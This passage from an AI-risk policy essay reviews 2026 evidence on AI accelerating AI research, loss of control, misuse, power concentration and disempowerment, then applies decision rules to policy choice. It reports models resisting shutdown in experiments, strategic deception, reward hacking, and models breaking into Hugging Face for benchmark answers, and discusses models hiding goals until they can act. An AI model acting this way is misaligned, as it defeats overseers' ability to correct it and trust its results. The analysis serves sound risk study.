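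Outsiders can see only part of the trend, because some models are unreleased. With those models included, the trend does not fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The public models alone could fit that pattern, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the frontier should now be moving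 four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts disagree mainly about why the fast pace has continued. METR's reasons are redacted. Later data should help settle this, because a new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while a feedback loop would keep raising it.

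### From faster research to a takeoff

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling in the rate of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she treats progress as coming from training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one and the total has doubled from two to four, algorithms must now contribute three. If labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress without extra compute takes about nine times the labour. Cotra estimates roughly ten times, because good ideas get harder to find, but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, although people often overestimate how much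 a tool helps them.

A large speed-up today doesn't guarantee an explosion later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims: that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks METR's result strongly supports the first and moderately supports the second. The feedback loop has three links:

1. **Better models do more research.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
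2. **More research labour raises total research effort.** Progress has roughly doubled without a matching increase in compute, which rules out the view that compute already holds everything back. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later.
3. **More research effort produces better models.** This link looks slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent gains came from progress being easier than expected.

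Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion may or may not happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is more than society can handle. People could lose track of AI development at that speed, so the policy case for slowing down doesn't depend on an explosion.

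### A threshold and a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra explains is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's share prospectus first warned that the company might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had crossed it. The filing is evidence of what the company's leaders expect, and they have seen the redacted data. But a company about to sell shares also has reasons to advertise rapid progress.

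On the same day, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would choose such an AI, working alone, over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

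The forecasters get dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028 by extending recent trends in straight lines or simple curves. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they derive from METR's report. Before the report, the most aggressive version of that model gave this speedup less than a 4% chance. They haven't worked out why the model was wrong, and a surprise that large is a reason to distrust its new dates too.

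Their record this year also shows how quickly such judgements change. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which they later raised to roughly 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had hardly moved. By November, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

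METR's report was the biggest reason for that change, so the forecast is not independent evidence. Someone who thinks fast takeoff is 30% likely, and that METR's result is twice as likely if fast takeoff is right as if it is wrong, should raise their credence to 46%. If they then treat the forecast as separate evidence of equal strength, they will reach 63% by counting much of the same data twice.

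### Would such an AI escape control?

Rapid research leads to AI takeover only if the models also have unintended goals and act on them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that theories of takeover rely on. Three of the reviewers independently scored every study on whether it measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

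The reviewers classed a study as "speculative" if it failed any of the three criteria, whatever it found. If most of the scores indicated caution, they rated the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result. They rated a property "highly plausible" only if most of the scores were good. The table shows how many assessments supported each property and how many went against it.

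| Property | Meaning | For | Against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carries out plans on its own | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copies itself and keeps the copies running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learns a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
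| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its developers score it | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and uses facts about its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causes false beliefs to get what it wants | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. In one experiment on self-preservation, for example, many models took harmful action to avoid being shut down. But the scenario left them no other way to achieve their goal, so they may have just been solving the problem they were given. Stricter scoring would make most of the properties speculative, though strategic deception would stay weakly plausible. More generous scoring would make situational awareness weakly plausible, and it is the only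 property whose rating could change direction.

The review has biases in both directions. The reviewers favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, and still found no strong support. But they stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so the models studied are more than a year old. Good evidence about the most dangerous abilities may also be impossible to get responsibly, because nobody should let a model try to spread across the real internet to see if it can.

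An incident in July 2026 came close to being an unplanned version of that experiment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get a benchmark's answers, showing agency and something very like reward hacking outside the laboratory, where the reviewed studies were weakest. However, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test, and pursuing a higher score on one task is different from holding a hidden goal for months. The break-in makes loss of control more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether models pursue separate aims at all, which Barak doubts.

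### Attacks by people

The misuse model predicts more attacks as AI makes the necessary skills easier to acquire, and eventually a catastrophic one. On 3 November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. By then, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but no matching rise in attacks exploiting them, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

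Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, which security teams had built to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Restricting only open or only closed models would therefore leave attackers another route.

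The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This fits the normal-technology view as well as the misuse model, because familiar defences still work where people use them. But a count of attacks is little help in estimating how severe the worst AI-enabled attack could be.

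The reassurance may not last. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) states that the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours, and good practice will keep stopping most attacks only if organisations carry it out much faster.

For biology, the public evidence is older and harder to interpret. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally viable. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that an OpenAI model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical laboratory questions. Today's models are much stronger than those in either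 study. Neither result shows whether a novice with a good adviser could get the materials and do the work, which is what Amodei and his critics disagree about.

A period without catastrophes is weak evidence about how often such rare events happen. If AI led to a catastrophic biological attack once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in two years.

### Who holds the strongest models?

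If power is concentrating, a few companies should pull away from the rest, and a few people should decide who else may use their models. Revenue gives some support to the first prediction. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold, the faster one would have 74% of their combined revenue after a year. Such rates rarely last, though, and revenue is only a rough guide to who has the best AI.

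The lead has also changed hands. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI dominated the frontier after 2024 until Anthropic caught up and replaced it, and the best open model was only about three months behind in December. A lead would be permanent only if the leader's gains compounded faster than rivals could copy them. Both of METR's explanations for the gap between Anthropic's figure of 1.9 and the 1.4 for all developers concern measurement, so the gap may not be the start of such a lead.

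Control over access is more concentrated than the market. In 2026 Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, the White House kept others out, and one official letter shut off two models for everyone. Outside scrutiny also depends on permission. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

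These facts show that a few actors increasingly hold the means for a power grab, but not whether any of them intends one. The government lifted its June order within three weeks, which suggests that the companies and their customers still had influence, or that the officials never wanted lasting control. Secret loyalties would not show up in market data.

### Are people losing influence?

Gradual disempowerment should first appear as falling demand for human work, and then as institutions that attend less to people. Early studies disagree about the first step. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar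 and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

Both studies can be right, since employers may stop hiring beginners before they cut anyone's pay. The Danish data end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and could not do a day's work alone. The American decline might have other causes that affected the same occupations. Neither study can show whether displaced workers will find new roles, as workers did after earlier waves of automation, or AI will take those too.

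The handover has gone furthest inside technology companies. Alphabet says AI generates half of Google's new code. Bot Mutiny reports that AI at Anthropic still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that researchers described "signs of life". Software is unusually easy to delegate because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Ministries and courts have no such test, so the figures from AI companies probably overstate how fast other institutions will follow.

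Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let this continue. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that resists it. They follow technical trends and assume that societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He answers with a metaphor from the history of weapons, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

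People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. The employees' letter, the calls to nationalise AI companies and the three bills in Congress all fit his prediction, since each is largely a response to AI that doesn't exist yet.

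Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who hold that people would lose all influence only if they failed to act together. None of the 2026 protests has yet slowed AI much. He does show that gradual disempowerment is unlikely to go smoothly. But resistance can backfire, because a government facing mass unrest has a reason to buy AI that will obey it. Conflict might then turn gradual disempowerment into power concentration.

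### Telling the threat models apart

An observation favours one threat model only if it would be less likely under the others. Much of what happened in 2026 fits at least two threat models, and the table lists future observations that might distinguish between them.

| Observation | Accounts it fits | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models improve faster | Fast takeoff and power concentration | Whether rivals speed up too or fall behind |
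| AI agents break into Hugging Face | Fast takeoff and the normal-technology view | Whether a model pursues one hidden aim across unrelated tasks |
| Cyberattacks increase | Misuse and the normal-technology view | Whether attacks succeed against organisations that patch quickly |
| One official order shuts off two models | Misuse and power concentration | Whether a court can overturn the next such order |
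| Young workers lose ground in exposed jobs | Gradual disempowerment and the normal-technology view | Whether they find other work or labour's share of income falls |

Evidence could settle the first row soonest. If progress at several companies keeps accelerating through 2027 without faster growth in compute, the normal-technology view will be hard to defend for AI research, even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly. If the pace levels off, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much more likely.

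Good behaviour by AI models is less informative than it seems. A model with hidden goals of its own and a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would both do their work well until they had a chance to act. Years without an incident would therefore be evidence against careless AI and clumsy plotters, but only weak evidence against capable plotters.

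## How should one choose while unsure which threat model is right?

By December 2026 the evidence had made some threat models more likely without ruling any of them out, and governments had to choose policies anyway. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, and in the worked example below most of these rules favour a modest policy that helps under every threat model. A policy that helps greatly against one danger but worsens another suits only someone who is fairly confident about which danger is greatest, or who thinks one disaster is far worse than the rest. Even that person may do better to wait if nobody could reverse the policy later.

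### An invented example

The table uses invented numbers for three policies: publishing the weights of frontier models, merging the leading developers into one government-led project, and requiring transparency with outside audits. Each number is how much harm the policy prevents compared with doing nothing, and a minus sign means it adds harm. The example assumes that exactly one of the four threat models is right, to keep the arithmetic simple.

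| Policy | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | −3 | −6 | +6 | +2 |
| Centralised project | +3 | +4 | −8 | −2 |
| Transparency with audits | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on one rule, dominance, which rules out an option if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. Doing nothing scores zero in every column, so transparency dominates it. But none of the three policies dominates another, and Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain.

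### Expected value

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, calculated with the same sum used to find when a policy flips sign. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, trace the argument for this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions acts as if they assign a probability to every possible state of the world and maximise expected utility.

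Here are the results for three policymakers with different credences.

| Credences in the four threat models, in the order above | Open release | Centralised project | Transparency with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | −0.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 35%, 45%, 10%, 10% | −2.95 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 20% | 3.10 | −4.50 | 1.60 |

Each policymaker should choose a different policy, though all three agree on every effect. To find where the answer changes, call the credence in power concentration p and divide the rest equally among the other three threat models. The expected values are then

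Open release: 6p − 7(1 − p)/3

Transparency with audits: 2p + (1 − p)

They are equal when p is 10/22, or about 45%. By the same calculation, the centralised project is better than transparency only when p is below about 6%. Transparency is therefore best for any p between 15% and 40%, so a policymaker who is unsure where p falls in that range doesn't need a more precise estimate.

Equal credences depend on how you divide up the possibilities, so they are not a neutral starting point. If the first policymaker splits power concentration into a coup by a president and a coup by a company, there are five columns with 20% each, and power concentration gets 40% in total. The expected value of open release rises from −0.25 to 1.0, although the policymaker has learned nothing. Greaves (2016) illustrates this in *Cluelessness* with a shelf of books. Suppose you know only that someone will draw one.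 The chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", and much less if you list every colour.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a large one should happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

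That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months in a tournament trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. The estimate at the 75th percentile of AI experts was at least 100 times the estimate at the 25th percentile of forecasters.

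Track records don't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. Narayanan and Kapoor think a guess can't justify government restrictions on what people may do, though they don't object to such forecasts in principle or to companies using them privately.

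Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. A more general reply is that any choice implies some weighting of the possibilities. A government that prefers transparency to open release acts as if it gives power concentration a weight below about 45%, even if no official writes down a number. In Anderson and Zachary's formal version of this point, a decision rule that implies no probabilities will sometimes break one of the conditions people expect of rational choice.

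A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's other claim, that restricting AI would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to do good if the risk is high as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a risk estimate of 3% should not settle a policy when equally informed people say 0.3%. Break-even credences make the disagreement easier to handle, since a policymaker needs to know only whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Most of the tournament's forecasters should accept a policy that is worth having whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, but few should accept one that requires a risk of 20%.

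### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret under a threat model is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would achieve under that model. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the threat models is smallest.

| Policy | Fast takeoff | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Largest regret |
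|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Centralised project | 0 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Transparency with audits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Transparency has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is not the best policy under any single threat model. According to Anderson and Zachary, public planners like the minimax regret rule partly because a fixed procedure without probabilities protects them from accusations of favouritism.

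People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst result. Both favour transparency here, but they can differ. If a fast takeoff did 100 units of harm under every policy, on top of the effects in the first table, every policy's worst result would come from fast takeoff. The centralised project would then be the maximin choice, because −97 is better than −99 or −103. Compared with transparency, it gains 2 units under fast takeoff but loses 10 under power concentration, and that loss doesn't count under maximin. Transparency would still be the minimax regret choice, because adding the same harm to every policy leaves regrets unchanged.

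The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice. A lobbyist might propose a fourth policy, publishing everything, including models built for the army, with effects of −10, −12, +13 and +3. This raises the best possible result under power concentration to 13, and so raises the largest regret of transparency from 4 to 11. Open release then becomes the recommended policy, because its largest regret is still 10. The new policy has a largest regret of 16, so adding it only helps open release, which is the policy the lobbyist actually wants. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls this kind of failure well known, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit it when they compete for public projects.

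Anderson and Zachary also show that the result often depends on very few scenarios, so avoiding arbitrary probabilities can still leave an arbitrary choice of scenarios. In the example, misuse and power concentration determine all three of the largest regrets, so deleting fast takeoff and gradual disempowerment from the table would not change any of them.

### Robust decision making

RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, addresses what it calls deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. All three are true of AI policy. In the book's method, analysts use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of possible futures rather than predict a single one. They test a strategy on these futures, search for the ones where it fails, revise it and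 test it again. They are looking for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with its alternatives in most futures and by most people's values. RAND tried this on sustainable development and arrived at ten-year environmental targets, with policies that governments would adjust each year and relax if costs rose too far.

A small version of this test can be applied to the table. If you treat every possible combination of credences alike, transparency has the highest expected value in about 55% of them, open release in 23% and the centralised project in 21%. The case for transparency therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of beliefs, though these percentages aren't probabilities. RAND also asks how far the probabilities would have to move to change the conclusion. For the second policymaker, who favours the centralised project, moving six percentage points of credence from misuse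 to power concentration would put transparency ahead, and few people know their credences that precisely.

The effects need testing too. If audits gave false reassurance, transparency might do harm instead of good under fast takeoff. With equal credences, that harm would have to reach 4 units before doing nothing was just as good.

A robust choice can still fall well short of the best available result. RAND suggests dividing each regret by that best result, because losing $100 matters more when the most you could have made was $200 than when it was $1 million. By this measure, transparency gives up between 50% and 75% of the achievable benefit under every threat model. RAND concedes that the approach suits people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes, and that someone who finds the present situation intolerable may prefer a gamble. Someone who expects an AI takeover unless governments take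 drastic action is in that position.

### Arguments that keep reversing the answer

All these rules assume that the table has the right signs. In a 2014 talk, Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, described how one overlooked argument can reverse a plan, as when a hiker discovers that the magnet in the compass has come loose. He called such an argument a crucial consideration. His example of a whole series of them is whether to fund nanotechnology:

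- Fund it, because it could improve medicine and energy.
- Don't, because terrorists could use it to make new weapons.
- Fund it, because otherwise less responsible people will develop it first.
- Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare.
- Fund it, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins.
- Oppose it, because superintelligence might arrive first and remove the danger.
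- Don't oppose it, because that would alienate the scientists whose help you need.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the series ended there. New arguments could likewise keep changing the verdict on open release. Suppose one showed that open models help defenders so much that the effect of open release under misuse is +1 instead of −6. With equal credences, the expected value of open release would rise from −0.25 to 1.5, above that of transparency. Bostrom advises changing your mind by less than a new argument seems to require, since another may follow. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that a later argument will restore the old figure should use the weighted average, −1.8, which gives open release an expected value of 0.8 rather than 1.5.

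He also recommends more analysis and advises against hasty action, especially if it is irrevocable. It is hard to know when to stop analysing, though, because there could always be another argument, and a government that waited to hear them all would never act.

Greaves explains why some of this uncertainty is harder to deal with than the rest. Helping an old woman across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, cause a dictator to be born. But not helping her might do the same, just as plausibly, so the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect one choice to have better long-term consequences and real reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is charities that save children from malaria, which may also change the size of the population,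 for better or worse. Most of the disputed AI policies involve complex cluelessness.

Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a person should hold a set of credences instead of a single one. An adviser's set might consist of the three rows of the expected-value table. Under Greaves's liberal rule, a policy is permissible unless some other policy is better on every row, so all three policies are permissible. Under her restrictive rule, a policy is impermissible if another is better on any row, so none of the three is permissible. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether each policy is permissible. The adviser can still reject doing nothing, because transparency is better on every row.

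Greaves allows that a sceptic may be right that people should simply settle on some credences and act on them. In *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant made the practical objection that similar arguments apply to his own interests, yet he wasn't about to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. For a policymaker, the useful part of Greaves's argument is that not knowing how to weigh two sets of reasons doesn't justify giving them equal weight.

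### Dividing votes or money

Bostrom also describes a way to act on several moral theories at once. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. The same idea can apply to threat models.

With equal credences, the fast-takeoff and misuse delegates would prefer the centralised project, and the gradual-disempowerment delegates and the fourth group would prefer open release. If a coin toss broke the tie, the fast-takeoff and gradual-disempowerment delegates would each expect a result of 0, and the other two groups would each expect −1. Transparency would be no group's first choice, but it gives every group at least 1, so all of them should accept it as a compromise.

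Bargaining protects minority views less when credences are uneven. With the second policymaker's credences, supporters of the centralised project would have 80% of the seats and little reason to compromise. The power-concentration delegates could still trade, perhaps by supporting the project in return for outside auditors whom its leaders couldn't dismiss. The result depends on how the delegates bargain, and Bostrom offers the model as a metaphor without precise rules.

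Dividing a research budget is simpler. A foundation with $100 million could spend $25 million on each of four threat models, and it would probably learn more than by spending everything on one, because the first studies in a neglected field tend to be the most valuable. Dividing money between opposing policies makes less sense, because a funder who paid for one campaign to merge the AI companies and another for open weights could end up with neither.

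### How bad is each disaster?

A unit of harm in the table is equally bad in every column. If the numbers instead measured changes in the probability of each disaster, each column would also need a weight for how bad its disaster would be. Some people who study AI-enabled coups consider the possibility that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, with humanity losing about 10% of the value of its future rather than nearly all of it.

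Multiplying the power-concentration column by a tenth changes which policy is best. With equal credences, the centralised project has an expected value of 1.05 and transparency 0.80. The project has the higher expected value whenever the weight on power concentration is below a fifth. Two policymakers with identical credences could therefore disagree about the centralised project just because one finds dictatorship more tolerable than the other.

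There are good replies to the argument that a coup would be welcome if it ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover. By the same ratio, that argument might seem to apply to anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10%. But the race between countries could continue after a coup. A coup leader would also have to evade audits and follow AI plans that nobody else had checked, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take control. And if the AI handed power to the leader instead of keeping it, the AI was probably controllable, so a takeover was already unlikely in that future. For example, the risk of AI takeover might be 30% overall but only 5% in futures where a leader could rely on AI. In those futures, the coup would reduce the future's value by 10% to avoid a 5% chance of losing nearly all of it.

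A very large weight on one threat can decide the choice even when that threat is unlikely. Some people consider extinction incomparably worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all future lives. If fast takeoff had a weight of 100 and the other threat models kept a weight of 1, the centralised project would be better than transparency for anyone who gave fast takeoff more than about a 1.6% chance and divided the remaining probability equally among the others. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A policymaker can guard against this problem by checking whether the choice stays the same under several plausible weights. If it depends on a weight of 100, citizens who reject that weight can fairly object.

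### What is better information worth?

If the policymaker with equal credences learned which threat model was right before choosing, they would pick the centralised project for fast takeoff or misuse, and open release for power concentration or gradual disempowerment. Their expected result would be (3 + 4 + 6 + 2)/4, or 3.75, compared with 1.25 for the best policy chosen without that information. Perfect information would therefore be worth 2.5 units. Learning only whether power concentration was right would raise the expected result to 2.75. Perfect information would be worth less to the other two policymakers, 1.8 and 1.6 units, because they are already more confident.

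New information is useful for this choice only if it could change which policy one picks. If a study raised the first policymaker's credence in power concentration from 25% to 35%, transparency would still be the best policy. Research money should go first to questions whose answers could move people's credences across a break-even point.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay counting a policy's effect on evidence alongside its benefits and risks. Transparency with audits produces evidence directly, a benefit the table leaves out.

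### Choices that nobody can undo

Waiting for information helps only if the choice is still open when the information arrives. A government might, for example, learn which threat model is right after half of each policy's effect has occurred. It could permanently adopt the policy that looks best at the start, or begin with transparency and then switch to whatever the evidence supports.

| Credences, in the same order | Best policy now, kept permanently | Transparency first, then the best policy |
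|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.25 (transparency) | 2.50 |
| 35%, 45%, 10%, 10% | 1.85 (centralised project) | 2.38 |
| 10%, 10%, 60%, 20% | 3.10 (open release) | 3.15 |

Even the third policymaker, who strongly favours open release, does slightly better by waiting, since nobody can withdraw published weights. For the second policymaker, the choice depends only on whether the merger can be reversed. If it would be permanent, this policymaker should also wait. If the government could break the project up once the evidence arrived, starting it immediately would be worth 2.75, and the second policymaker should go ahead.

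The table overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the evidence is conclusive and that the government acts on it. If nine tenths of the effects came before the evidence, as they might in a fast takeoff, the second and third policymakers would do better to act at once on what they already believed. Delay can also have irreversible effects, because a company might gain so much power while a government studied the question that no later policy could restrain it.

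### Policies in combination

Governments can combine policies. Adding the effects of transparency to those of the centralised project gives 4, 5, −6 and −1, an average of 0.5, which is worse than transparency alone. But the effects may not simply add. If independent audits also halved the 8 units of harm that the project does under power concentration, the average would rise to 1.5, and the combination would be the best choice for someone with equal credence in each threat model.

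A single project could instead make transparency less effective. The auditors would have no rival developer to tell them what to look for, and the project's leaders might have enough influence to choose the auditors. If transparency therefore lost its whole benefit under the power-concentration threat model, the combination would average zero. The order matters because auditors who are already established, with their own funding and legal powers, have a better chance of restraining a new project than auditors the project sets up for itself.

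### Commitments triggered by evidence

A government can also decide now what it will do if particular evidence appears. RAND calls such strategies adaptive. They include actions that make good futures more likely, hedges against bad ones, and signposts, which are observations that signal a need to change course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve that would keep emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. A limit on the computing power a company uses for AI research could tighten if independent evaluators found that progress had doubled, and expire if they found no acceleration for two years. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends conditional controls and regular revision, because public policy should not depend on a single forecast of AI progress.

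Break-even credences help determine how much evidence should trigger a change of policy. Someone with equal credences should prefer open release to transparency only after seeing evidence at least 2.5 times as likely if power concentration is the right threat model as if it is wrong. Suppose a warning sign, such as a second secret order withdrawing a model, would appear 80% of the time if power concentration were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. Seeing the sign would raise the credence in power concentration from 25% to 57%. A government that kept transparency until the sign appeared and then released weights would raise its expected value from 1.25 to 1.55. But about 43% of the time the sign appeared, it would be a false alarm, and the released weights would stay public. An irreversible step should therefore require several independent signs, though one can reasonably justify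 a temporary limit.

RAND warns that leaders sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can postpone a hard choice or leave it to someone else. Writing into law what evidence would trigger a policy change makes this more difficult, particularly if an independent body decides whether that evidence has appeared. The body would need protection from both companies and officials, because a company could tune its models to stay below the threshold and an official could declare an emergency to use the powers that come with it. Flexibility can also be a disadvantage in negotiations. RAND notes that a reputation for inflexibility sometimes wins concessions, and a rival who knows exactly what would end a pause may try to bring it about.

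### A procedure for policymakers

1. **List the options.** Include doing nothing and the likely combinations. For each threat model, ask someone who takes it seriously to judge every option's effect. Drop any option that another one dominates.
2. **Look for the break-even points.** Calculate which credences, and which weights on the disasters, would change the choice. If reasonable people are all on the same side, stop arguing about the exact numbers.
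3. **Test the choice.** Change the most disputed signs, divide the threat models differently and compare the largest regrets. Remove extreme proposals that nobody intends to adopt.
4. **Start with what helps everywhere.** Prefer measures that also produce evidence, and check that passing them won't prevent stronger ones later.
5. **Make restrictions earn their place.** Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, would restrict an AI capability only if the possible harm is high, other measures are insufficient and there is a targeted way to intervene.
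6. **Treat irreversible steps differently.** Wait for better evidence unless the delay would probably do more harm than a mistake. If waiting is too dangerous, choose the version that is easiest to undo.
7. **Write down what would change the decision.** Name the evidence, the response, the deadline and the independent body that will judge whether the evidence has appeared.
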